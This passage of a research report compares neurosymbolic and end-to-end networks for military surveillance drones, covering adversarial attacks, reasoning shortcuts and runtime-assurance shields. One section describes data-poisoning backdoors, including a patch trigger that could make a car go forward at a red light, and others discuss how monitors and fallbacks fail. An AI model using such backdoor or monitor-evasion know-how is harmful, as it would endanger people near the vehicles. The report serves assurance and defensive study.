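| Task | Neural accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Adversarial success, neural | Adversarial success, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
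| Leaf identification (11 classes) | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Spoken words (13 words) | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |
| Pathfinder (tracing lines) | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |

The ranges cover different values of k. The rates cannot be compared across tasks because the researchers used weaker attacks on some of them. They also give no margins of error for these results, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

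For CIFAR-10, the hybrid's network predicts 11 attributes, such as "has wheels" and "is mammal", and the program looks up the matching class. The lookup table defines a cat as a mammal with retractable claws and a dog as a mammal with neither these claws nor hooves. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so they rarely show claws. The network therefore has to recognize the cat by other features and then predict claws that aren't visible. Similarly, the table separates deer from horses by their antlers, which most female deer lack. Predicting these attributes gives the system an extra chance to make a mistake without adding new information about the picture.

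The attack reduced both versions to an accuracy of 4% or less. Under accidental corruption, the neural version was still right on 62% of the photographs, compared with 58% for the hybrid with k = 1. The success rate can mislead here because it doesn't reflect the neural version's higher starting accuracy. By that measure the hybrid looks slightly more robust, since it lost 18.6% of its accuracy and the neural version lost 19.6%.

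The leaf program identifies a species from the shape, margin and texture of a leaf, and the speech program identifies a word from up to six phonemes (units of sound). Richards and colleagues do not explain why these hybrids were easier to attack, but one plausible reason is that the attacker has several targets. If the leaf program needs the correct shape, margin and texture, changing any one of them can be enough to produce the wrong species.

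### Confidence, speakers and training data

The hybrids had no general advantage in calibration. On the digit tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about the same for both versions, except in the five-digit sum that the neural version failed to learn. On CIFAR-10, it was 13 percentage points for the neural version and 16 to 18 for the hybrids. The largest gap was usually worse for the hybrids, and on speech it was 34 to 69 points for them and 19 for the neural version. Part of the hybrids' miscalibration may be an artefact, because the probabilities that Scallop gives to the possible answers do not always add up to 1. But it would still matter on a drone whose monitor switches to the fallback when confidence drops below a threshold, because the monitor will act too late if the system reports 90% confidence when it is right only 60% of the time.

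The hybrid's accuracy gap between well-represented and less-represented groups of speakers depended on k. The gap was 11.2 points with k = 3 and 2.6 points with k = 20, compared with 6.5 points for the neural version. For a surveillance drone, the nearest equivalent would be the accuracy gap between common and rare vehicles, which nobody measured here.

Researchers often claim that hybrids need less training data, and the hybrid needed much less to learn to add three digits. With 5% of the data, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the neural version. With 25% of the data, the hybrid reached 96% and the neural version 93%.

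The advantage disappeared on the other kinds of tasks. With 5% of the data, the hybrid scored 30% on CIFAR-10 and the neural version scored 41%. On speech, the hybrid scored 42% and the neural version 45%. When the program can add, the network doesn't have to learn addition, but the CIFAR-10 program requires the network to learn eleven attributes instead of ten classes.

### When the symbols have the wrong meanings

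The hybrids compared worst with the purely neural systems on Pathfinder, where the system has to determine whether a line connects two dots. The network estimates the probability that each of 1,024 pixels contains a dot and that each of 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels is connected. The program then looks for a path from one dot to the other.

When Richards and colleagues plotted these estimates, they found that the network drew much the same pattern on every picture instead of locating the dots or the lines. It switched a single dot on or off to make the program answer "connected" or "not connected". This reasoning shortcut was as accurate as the neural version, but the attack then eliminated nearly all of the hybrid's accuracy.

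The researchers link the shortcut to this vulnerability. This is plausible because an attacker only has to change the one feature the shortcut relies on, but the evidence comes from a single task. The neural version may also have used a shortcut, but it has no nodes or connections that could be plotted to reveal one.

The counting task shows how easily a shortcut can arise. Suppose the network reads every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 3:

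| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Count of 3s and 4s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True digits | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Network's reading | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The count is right for every possible set of pictures. Training adjusts the network only when the final answer is wrong, so it never corrects the swap, no matter how many pictures are added.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, treated shortcuts as unintended best solutions to the training problem. This makes it possible to count them. Let g be the true symbols in an example, α a way of relabelling them, and β the program that turns symbols into an answer. Then:

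number of shortcuts = (number of relabellings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

In the counting task, if the network reads each picture separately, it can label a 3 or a 4 as either of those two digits, and each of the other eight digits as any of those eight. That gives 2² × 8⁸ − 1, or 67,108,863, shortcuts, where the −1 excludes the correct labelling. Richards and colleagues do not report how often their networks read individual digits correctly, so the hybrid that resisted attack well in this task may have been confusing 3s with 4s.

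The sum task is safer because two 3s have to add up to 6, so a network that gives every 3 the same label must label them 3. The same argument works for the other digits. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the full addition task has no shortcuts if the network reads each digit separately.

Whether a task has shortcuts depends on four things:

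- **The rules.** Addition distinguishes a 3 from a 4, while counting them together does not.
- **The training examples.** If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums are still right.
- **The training objective.** Engineers can also require the system to redraw the picture from its symbols. This stops it from giving a 3 and a 5 the same label, but a swap survives because each label still corresponds to one digit.
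- **The network's freedom.** Suppose the pictures show two bits (each 0 or 1) and the answer is whether they differ. A network that reads both bits together has 15 shortcuts. One that reads them separately has only one, which swaps 0 and 1.

Shortcuts can also affect hybrids other than Scallop and DeepProbLog. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that they can affect any hybrid whose training rewards correct answers without checking the symbols, including designs that put the rules into the training loss.

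*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another, simpler shortcut, in which networks satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. A drone's network could satisfy the rule "if a person is below, stay above 30 metres" by never detecting anyone. This shortcut is most likely when the rules provide most of the training signal and there are few labelled examples.

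A shortcut causes harm when the rules change, as with the drone that confused pedestrians and cyclists. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, but whose network confuses the two. The car still stops whenever it should, but an ambulance that used the same network and was allowed to cross red lights could fail to stop for pedestrians. An ANSR drone is vulnerable to this problem because DARPA expects the drone's specifications to change.

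### Can a tester find the fault?

Defenders of hybrid systems can reply that Pathfinder is a success for them, because the researchers found the fault by looking at the symbols, whereas the same fault in an end-to-end network would have gone unnoticed. This is a good argument about assurance, but finding the fault didn't make the system more robust, since the hybrid was still easier to attack after everyone knew about the shortcut.

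It also depends on someone checking the symbols against reality. Richards and colleagues rated hybrids as more interpretable because they produce intermediate symbols, but did not measure how often people catch faults by checking those symbols. In Pathfinder, anyone can see that a dot is in the wrong place. To find the swapped digits, a tester needs only a few pictures labelled with the correct digit, since the first picture labelled 3 exposes the swap. Exposing a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights only at night would take far more labelled pictures.

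A hybrid system's confidence often doesn't reveal whether it has chosen the wrong symbol. Suppose a network can't determine whether "pedestrian" or "red light" is the right symbol for an input. It should give each a 50% probability and be certain that one of them is present. But many hybrids treat symbols as independent to save computing time. Independent probabilities of 50% imply a 25% chance that neither is present, so the car would sometimes fail to stop. Training therefore pushes the network to become certain about one symbol, even if it is the wrong one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that this independence assumption keeps hybrids from detecting their own shortcuts.

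Engineers can instead train several copies of the hybrid and compare their symbols, which doesn't require correct labels. If one copy swaps 3 and 4 and another doesn't, the two will label every 3 and 4 differently, even though their counts agree. However, all the copies might learn the same shortcut, so agreement doesn't prove that the symbols are right.

Engineers can also look for shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss turns the formula above into a logic problem and estimates the number of solutions. A newer procedure checks only whether the rules allow any shortcut. Both analyse the task, so they can show that a shortcut is possible but not whether a particular network has learned it.

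The obvious remedy is to label the symbols as well as the answers. This can take a lot of labelling, and in the worst case it requires examples of every combination of symbols. A network that uses *prototypes* needs fewer labels, because it classifies each object by its similarity to a few labelled examples. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that with very few labels, prototypes made networks significantly better at learning the right symbols, both on synthetic tasks, including one with handwritten digits, and on dashcam pictures. The theory assumes that pictures of the same thing form a distinct cluster inside the network. That is plausible for handwritten 3s, but less so for pedestrians seen from many angles and in different weather.

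Engineers can also remove the ambiguity by changing the task. Training the same network to add the digits as well as count the 3s and 4s would eliminate the swap. For the car, they could add the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the training data includes people stepping into the road on a green light, a network that labels pedestrians as "red light" will then break that rule.

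These remedies have worked much better on toy problems than on driving. Marconato and colleagues list ten, four of which researchers had tested on BDD-OIA, a benchmark of dashcam pictures. None of the four prevented all the shortcuts there, not even labelling the symbols.

### Poisoned training data and a driving task

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also add a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training pictures and change their labels to the answer the attacker wants. The trained system behaves normally until it sees the trigger. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* on DeepProbLog hybrids and neural versions with the same perception network. They poisoned 10% of the training pictures and tried four kinds of trigger.

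In one of their tasks, the system reads a digit from a picture and multiplies it by a second number that the attacker can't change. The attacker can't make the hybrid answer 13, because no two digits have a product of 13. The neural version isn't limited to products of two digits, and the three triggers that worked on this task made it answer 13 in 60% to 89% of cases. To get the answer 0, the attacker only needs a trigger that makes the network read a 0. The same three triggers made the hybrid answer 0 at least 91% of the time.

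Corallo and colleagues call the largest success rate that the rules allow the *reachability* of the target. For a trigger that always makes the network read the same digit z, it is:

reachability of answer y = the largest share, over all z, of second numbers c for which z × c = y

An answer of 24 has a reachability of about 10%. If the trigger makes the network read the first number as a 6, for example, the product is 24 only when the second number is 4, which is one case in ten. Engineers can calculate this before any training.

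The driving task is closer to what a drone does. The network reports 21 yes-or-no facts about a traffic scene, and rules turn these into a decision to go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. Both versions chose exactly the right set of actions about 83% of the time on clean pictures. With a patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded in this share of the cases that the system had handled correctly without it:

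| What the attacker wants | Neural | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Go forward | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Stop | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Take no action | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Go forward and stop at once | 99.7% | 0% |
| Any wrong action | 94.6% | 95.7% |

The rules completely blocked the one request that contradicted them, which was for the car to go forward and stop at the same time, but made almost no difference to the others. An attacker who wanted to cause a crash would instead make the car go forward at a red light, which the rules allow whenever the network reports a clear road.

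The hybrid's network had learned the trigger just as the neural one had. Where the hybrid resisted the attack, its symbolic program only kept the network's misreading from producing the attacker's answer. It could do this in the multiplication task because the second number came from outside the picture. In the driving task, all 21 facts come from the picture the attacker altered, so the program has nothing independent to compare them with. Corallo and colleagues suggest adding trusted information to such tasks.

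A drone already has some of this information. If the check on the hospital's keep-out zone uses only the map and GPS, a printed pattern on a roof can't make the drone treat the zone as open, however it changes the camera's labels. An attacker would have to interfere with the GPS signal or the map. The rule about flying low over people lacks this protection because the drone relies on the camera alone to locate them.

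### From small pictures to flight

The results for exact rules probably carry over best. A drone has to calculate distances, check whether a point is inside a polygon and count vehicles. Engineers can write programs for these tasks, and the digit tasks suggest that a network trained to imitate those programs would be less robust. Recognizing an SUV from a list of its features is more like identifying a leaf, and there is little reason to expect symbols to make that more robust.

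The size of the advantage is much less certain. Each digit picture contains one centred digit, and the program is given the number of digits in advance. A drone's network has to find an unknown number of objects in a cluttered scene. If it misses a truck or detects the same one twice, the program will miscount even though its arithmetic is correct. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the available hybrid methods, mostly on academic data sets.

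The attacks also differ. The simulated attacker knows every weight in the network and alters each pixel slightly. Someone on the ground usually can't edit the camera's pixels, but can paint a roof or park a truck under a net. A painted roof changes a few pixels a lot, and the disguise has to keep working as the drone moves. We therefore can't use a 9% success rate for invisible changes to handwritten digits to estimate, even roughly, how often such a trick would work.

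The classifiers give one answer per picture, but a drone acts on its answer, which also affects what it sees next. A tracking rule could carry it through a short run of errors, or a mistaken detection could lead it away from the target for the rest of the mission. Comparisons of complete controllers can capture these effects, but the controllers also differ in other ways, such as speed, which may explain much of the programs' advantage in the simulated car races. A test of hybrid and end-to-end drones would need to match their speed and caution as well as their networks. Otherwise, the slower drone could look more robust only because it has more time to correct its mistakes.

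## Does a hybrid design reduce the work of assurance compared with an end-to-end network?

Even if a hybrid drone is no more robust than an end-to-end one, engineers may find it easier to assure. To compare the work, take a claim that both drones need: the drone never comes within 2 metres of a building. In this comparison, the hybrid has networks that report where the buildings are and a symbolic planner that chooses every move. Engineers could justify the claim in four ways:

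| Approach | Specification needed | Evidence produced | Assumptions left | What to redo after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test an end-to-end network | A pass mark for each flight and a description of the mission's conditions | A collision rate with a margin of error | The test flights resemble the mission | The flight tests, after any retraining |
| Formally verify an end-to-end network | The acceptable commands for every image in some set | A proof for that set | The set covers what the camera will record, and the model of the drone's motion is right | The whole proof, though a computer does most of the work |
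| Put runtime assurance around an end-to-end network | A safe region, a model of the drone's motion and a fallback | A proof that the monitor and fallback keep the drone in the region | The monitor knows where the buildings are, and the fallback acts in time | Nothing in the proof if only the network changes |
| Use a hybrid design | A safe region, a model of the drone's motion and a perception contract | A proof about the planner and measured error rates for perception | The contract holds on the mission | The proof if a rule changes, or the perception tests if a network changes |

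### Testing or verifying the network itself

Engineers need about 3,000 flights without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the drone breaks the 2-metre limit on fewer than one flight in 1,000. They cannot replace these flights with replays of recorded ones. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a small network to fly a simulated quadrotor through forests by imitating an expert program. The network's velocity commands were typically within 0.02 metres per second of the expert's on recorded expert flights, but it completed none of its 60 missions in the simulator.

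Lee found the reason by swapping inputs between recordings. Replacing the camera image changed the network's command by 0.01 metres per second, while replacing its record of the previous command changed it by 0.85. The network had learned to repeat its previous command. This scores well on a recording because an expert's commands change little from one moment to the next, but in flight nothing corrects the drone when it drifts.

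Lee then had the expert label the situations that the network itself got into, and retrained it on those. This version completed 38 of 180 test missions. Five later versions, trained on more data, did no better. One of them completed 28 missions, but only 12 were among the first version's 38. Some of the difference may be chance, since even the same network might not repeat all its successes. Still, a tester couldn't assume that the later version would succeed wherever the earlier one had.

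With formal verification, engineers don't have to repeat the flights, because they can run the same tool on the new weights. But proofs about camera images remain narrow, because nobody can specify every image that shows a building. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

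### How runtime assurance works

A monitor combined with a trusted fallback is also called the Simplex architecture. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) calls the same arrangement a "shield", while *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a shield as a monitor that instantly overwrites incorrect outputs.

*SOTER* (2018) presents a programming framework for robots and uses it to protect a surveillance drone:

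1. An unverified controller flies the drone.
2. At regular intervals, a decision module calculates everywhere the drone could get to within the next two intervals, whatever the controller commands.
3. If the drone could hit an obstacle in that time, the module gives control to a safe controller.
4. The safe controller steers the drone away from the obstacle.
5. Once the drone is far enough away that it could not hit anything within two intervals, the module returns control to the unverified controller.

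Suppose the drone flies at up to 10 metres per second and the module checks every 0.1 seconds. The drone can travel 2 metres in two intervals, so the module switches to the safe controller when a wall is within 2 metres plus the drone's braking distance. If the module checked only every half second, the 2 metres would become 10. In a street 15 metres wide, the drone is never more than 7.5 metres from the nearest wall, so the safe controller would always be flying it.

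Engineers can also blend the two sets of commands instead of switching. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on a modified F-16 fighter. The software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, from the aircraft's current state. If the manoeuvre would stay well within the limits, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the software gives more weight to the backup manoeuvre, until the backup has full control.

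The aircraft flew fourteen test scenarios over five flights. In some of them, the pilot tried to break the limits on altitude, position or acceleration, and the software enforced the limits every time. But an aircraft's instruments measure all three quantities directly, so these flights provide little evidence about whether the software can avoid objects that a camera has to detect.

### What fallbacks cost the mission

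Measurements give a mixed verdict on DARPA's view that fallbacks keep a vehicle safe but can cost it the mission.

In simulation, SOTER's drone flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours. A safe controller took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, about once an hour. The unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. The takeovers slowed the drone without necessarily ending its mission. On one route between obstacles, it took 10 seconds with the unverified controller alone, 14 with runtime assurance and 24 with the safe controller alone.

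Other fallbacks end the flight. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a six-rotor drone recovers by turning off its thrust and opening a parachute. If SOTER's drone had done that at each of its 109 takeovers, about 8% of five-minute flights would have ended early. The strength of DARPA's objection therefore depends heavily on whether the drone can continue its flight after a takeover.

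The drone also crashed 34 times, about once for every three successful takeovers. In each case the decision module had switched control, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time. The proof holds only if the safe controller runs on time. The researchers believe a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes.

A shield can even improve mission performance if the controller is bad enough, because a crash ends a mission too. Lee added a shield that remembers obstacles for 15 seconds, adjusts commands that would bring the drone too close to them, and backs the drone out along its own path if necessary. For the version that had completed 38 of 180 missions, the results were:

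| Outcome | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the mission | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

The extra timeouts are the drawback that DARPA predicted, but the drone completed more than twice as many missions. The shield has no formal guarantee, however, and the drone flew at only a little over one metre per second. Its crash rate of 22% is also far too high for use over a city.

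A count of fallbacks is also a poor measure of their cost. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They deliberately made the planner issue bad commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, and ran 108 drives with each monitor:

| Monitor | Fallbacks per drive | Share of missions completed |
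|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44% |
| Simplex, checking vehicle safety only | 1.4 | 44% |
| Checks whether the car is breaking a mission rule now | 30.3 | 44% |
| Predicts both vehicle safety and mission progress | 5.4 | 73% |

The best monitor intervened almost four times as often as Simplex and completed far more missions, because it rejected bad commands while the car could still recover. In a smaller test of 36 drives, the researchers replaced the planner with a pretrained neural driver. The same monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%, compared with 25% for a safety-only monitor. The benefit came from explicit knowledge of the mission, so the approach is both a hybrid solution and a form of runtime assurance.

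In all 30 drives where the best monitor did not prevent failure, the fallback had activated but was not enough. Twenty-four of these drives included a failure of basic vehicle safety. A monitor can detect danger correctly and still have a fallback that can't avoid it, so DARPA conceded too much when it said that runtime assurance ensures safety.

Fallbacks can also put a network in situations that its training did not cover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. If a shield pushes the robot sideways and the training examples contain no such push, the model's next commands may be unreliable. The paper's remedy is to train on more varied demonstrations.

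### When a shield gives the same guarantee

REVEL's safety proof did not depend on what its network computed. The same reasoning applies to the 2-metre claim. A shielded end-to-end network and a hybrid get the same guarantee if:

- the shield checks every command before it takes effect;
- a safe fallback is available from every state the shield allows;
- the shield's information about buildings is as accurate as the hybrid planner's;
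- the claim is that something bad never happens.

The fallback doesn't have to be symbolic either. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs in which a neural network proposes an escape path and a monitor checks it. If the network finds no new safe path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check.

The condition about information is usually the hardest to meet. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) points out that a meaningful guarantee requires an accurate model of perception uncertainty, and it treats agents the same way whether their decision logic is symbolic or neural. Replacing an end-to-end network with a symbolic planner therefore does not solve the perception problem.

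*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) offers a partial solution. Its perception system returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. Suppose the drone's perception system gives 5, 6, 7 and 8 metres as the possible distances to a keep-out zone. If, as in the earlier example, wind can push the drone 1 metre closer and the drone must stay 2 metres away, the shield would allow an advance of at most 2 metres.

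If the set contains the true distance 99% of the time, it will miss the true distance in about 30 of the 3,000 frames in a five-minute flight. Engineers can set a higher probability, but then the sets get larger and the drone flies more cautiously. They also have to consider whether the misses occur in consecutive frames.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared shields that receive the simulator's true state with shields that work from images and language. The shields with the true state consistently completed more tasks, with similar or fewer collisions.

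Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, shows how a guarantee can fail in practice. A shield keeps a robot arm away from an object, such as a glass, while a vision-language-action model called π0.5 performs a task. In simulation, the shield cut the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%, while task success barely changed, from 63% to 61%. On a real arm, the number of episodes with a collision fell from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16.

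This shield would provably prevent collisions if the object stayed still, the robot knew the object's exact shape and position, and a safe command always existed. In the experiments, the object moved and a camera estimated its shape and position. If the shield found no safe command, it let the model's original command through. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not as a proven guarantee. A hybrid planner that used the same camera and had no fallback when it found no safe command would have the same gaps in its assurance.

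A hybrid can offer more assurance when the claim is that the drone will finish its mission. A shield can stop an end-to-end network from hitting a building, but it can't guarantee that the network will photograph every street. With a symbolic planner, engineers can sometimes prove that the drone reaches every goal, as Vanderbilt researchers did for a drone on a small grid.

The two designs also become harder to tell apart as the safety rules become more complex. A shield that keeps the drone from flying low over people needs a network that detects people and a rule that uses the result. The drone then contains a small hybrid system, used only to block commands.

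### What a hybrid makes easier

Advocates emphasize that people can inspect symbolic decisions. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, write that symbolic systems are often transparent, which makes it relatively easy to understand why one reached a decision. But a record of those decisions, like the s(CASP) drone's justification trees, can show that a rule is wrong and still not show why a network missed a person. People can also find faults without symbols, as Lee did by swapping the self-copying network's inputs.

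A more practical advantage of separating perception from planning is that engineers can run a new detector on old footage and count its mistakes, since the detector's output doesn't change the recording. They can't test a new end-to-end controller this way, because its commands determine what the camera records next. However, a new planner may fly routes that give different views from those in the old footage, and a team that reuses the same recordings for years may end up tuning its detector to them.

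Suppose engineers make ten changes to a drone after it first passes its tests: four to the safety rules, three to the building detector, and three to how the drone chooses its route. If the drone is an end-to-end network, each change requires retraining and 3,000 new flights, or 30,000 flights in total. If it is a hybrid, the seven rule and route changes need new proofs, and only the three detector changes need new tests. Each detector change requires 3,000 encounters, or 9,000 in total, many of which could come from recordings.

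But a shielded end-to-end network with the same detector needs no more safety work than the hybrid. The rules are in the shield, so changing them requires a new proof but no new flights. Changing how the network chooses its route doesn't affect the proof. Engineers would still have to test whether the drone completes its missions, because a network trained under the old rules may keep triggering the new ones. For a collision claim, most of the reduction in work comes from separating the safety check from the rest of the software, which both designs do.

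The best evidence for local repair also comes from a shield. Lee knew that the network was copying its own commands and tried four training recipes to stop it. Without a shield, the resulting versions completed between 11% and 16% of their missions, compared with 21% for the first retrained version. This supports DARPA's complaint that retraining doesn't reliably remove a defect. Adding the shield raised the success rate of all six retrained versions by at least 30 percentage points. The evidence is limited to one small network design and one training run per recipe.

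Even after this repair, the crash rate with the same shield ranged from 22% to 43% depending on the version of the network. Without a proof that holds for every network, engineers have to repeat the safety tests whenever they retrain the network.

### What a hybrid makes harder

Explicit rules protect only against hazards someone thought to include. In Tsai and Hariri's tests, the monitors that checked only vehicle safety detected none of the faults that would ruin the mission, because their rules did not cover checkpoints or restricted areas. An end-to-end network might learn some unwritten rules from examples, but nobody could be sure which ones.

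A hybrid also requires evidence that an end-to-end design doesn't need. Engineers must show that its symbols have their intended meanings, and may have to label them separately to check for reasoning shortcuts. Every connection between components needs a specification too. If the detector measures distances from the drone's camera and the planner treats them as distances from the drone's centre, both can pass their own tests and the drone can still fly too close to a wall. Chiatti and colleagues describe industrial systems in which separately designed modules pass errors to each other and the whole system has no formal guarantee. They also warn that interfaces between language models and software tools can be brittle because the tools often require exact syntax.

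Symbolic reasoning can also be slow, as it was for the s(CASP) drone and REVEL, but a narrow safety check can be fast. Tsai and Hariri's best monitor took 0.08 milliseconds per step, and Agarwal's shield took 2.2 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. The π0.5 model that the shield protected took at least 177 milliseconds per call.

### The field's own account of assurance

In the RAIL principles, 17 researchers from universities and companies attempt to describe neurosymbolic design along four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The assurance scale runs from networks trained without requirements, which need external validation, to networks whose structure guarantees that they meet the requirements. Its middle range covers networks trained with logical constraints and networks with shield layers, which give forbidden outputs zero probability. Engineers can also verify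 a network after training.

Hybrid designs fall at many points on this scale, so knowing that a drone is neurosymbolic is little help in judging how well its engineers can assure it.

The RAIL definition is also very broad. It includes networks whose training incorporates physical laws, as well as ordinary industrial software that puts hand-written checks around a network. A shielded end-to-end network therefore counts as neurosymbolic, which removes much of the distinction between the two designs. The broad definition also makes it easy to credit neurosymbolic AI with successes that did not depend on the deep integration DARPA asked for.

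Chiatti and colleagues say assurances remain the most challenging of the four dimensions for industrial systems, but argue that symbolic approaches to assurance will remain essential. They cite a result that networks which generalize by meaning inevitably forget some things and falsely recall others. This supports checking a network's output, but it doesn't show that the component being checked should be a hybrid. The scales are also only qualitative, so they can't measure whether one drone needs less assurance work than another, and the researchers call for concrete metrics.

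### Did larger networks make the hybrid case obsolete?

DARPA's 2022 forecast that scaling was unsustainable now looks wrong. DARPA also argued that very large models are a poor fit for military needs, for several reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

The shortage of training data matters less than it did, because a team can start from a pretrained model instead of collecting images of every kind of car. ANSR teams do this, including Monash with NEUSIS and SRI with TrinityNS. Such models still need testing in the places where the drone will fly.

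Limited onboard computing power is still a problem for small drones. Lee calculates the delay for a 3-billion-parameter model on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. The model's weights take up 6 gigabytes, and a model that produces its commands one number at a time has to read all the weights for each number. At 68 gigabytes per second, each read takes 88 milliseconds. A command with four numbers therefore takes at least 0.35 seconds, during which a drone flying at 5 metres per second travels almost 2 metres.

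Newer designs partly avoid this delay by producing several commands at once. Agarwal reduced the time for each call to π0.5 on a laptop processor from 343 to 177 milliseconds. Each call supplies ten commands, enough for half a second of movement, so the computer can keep up. However, the system can't respond to anything that appears during that half second unless it has a faster component, such as a shield.

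Neither improvement addresses DARPA's objection about audit and trust. Without a shield, π0.5 completed 63% of its tasks in simulation but disturbed the object it should have avoided in 66% of episodes. It did both in about a third of all episodes, which a test of task success alone would have counted as successes. A larger model might make fewer such mistakes, but engineers would still need evidence of how often the remaining mistakes occur and what limits their consequences.

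Scaling has thus weakened the argument that only a hybrid can produce a capable drone more than it has weakened the argument for explicit safety checks. It may even make those checks more useful, because a team that uses another company's model may be unable to retrain or inspect it but can still put a shield around it.

### What regulators and the Pentagon ask for

Official guidance mostly specifies kinds of evidence and leaves the choice of architecture open. Runtime assurance is the design that comes closest to having official support, since ASTM, a standards organization, has published a standard for its use on unmanned aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* explains that the first version of the standard followed the Simplex architecture and a second version allowed other kinds of filter. A developer could use runtime assurance around either an end-to-end network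 or a hybrid planner.

The standard doesn't remove the need to assure the monitor and fallback. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) derives requirements for runtime assurance around a network that flies an aircraft in formation. The protection must activate only when necessary, and a contingency plan must cover its failure. A human safety pilot can take over in that design, but an ANSR drone flies without a pilot, so its designers would need a different contingency plan.

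The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning calls for evidence about the training data, the training process and the trained model's performance in a defined set of operating conditions. It also calls for explanations suited to the system's users. These explanations may be easier to provide for a hybrid, but its neural networks need the same evidence as any others. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, so it doesn't fully cover the approval of a drone that surveys a city on its own.

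US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems. It would matter for an ANSR drone mainly because of the effects payload. The directive requires rigorous verification and validation, realistic testing, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It doesn't require symbolic reasoning or prohibit end-to-end networks.

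The directive also calls for new tests after a system changes, to check that its critical safety features still work. This gives developers a reason to keep those features separate from the parts they expect to retrain, which they can do with either a shield or a hybrid planner.
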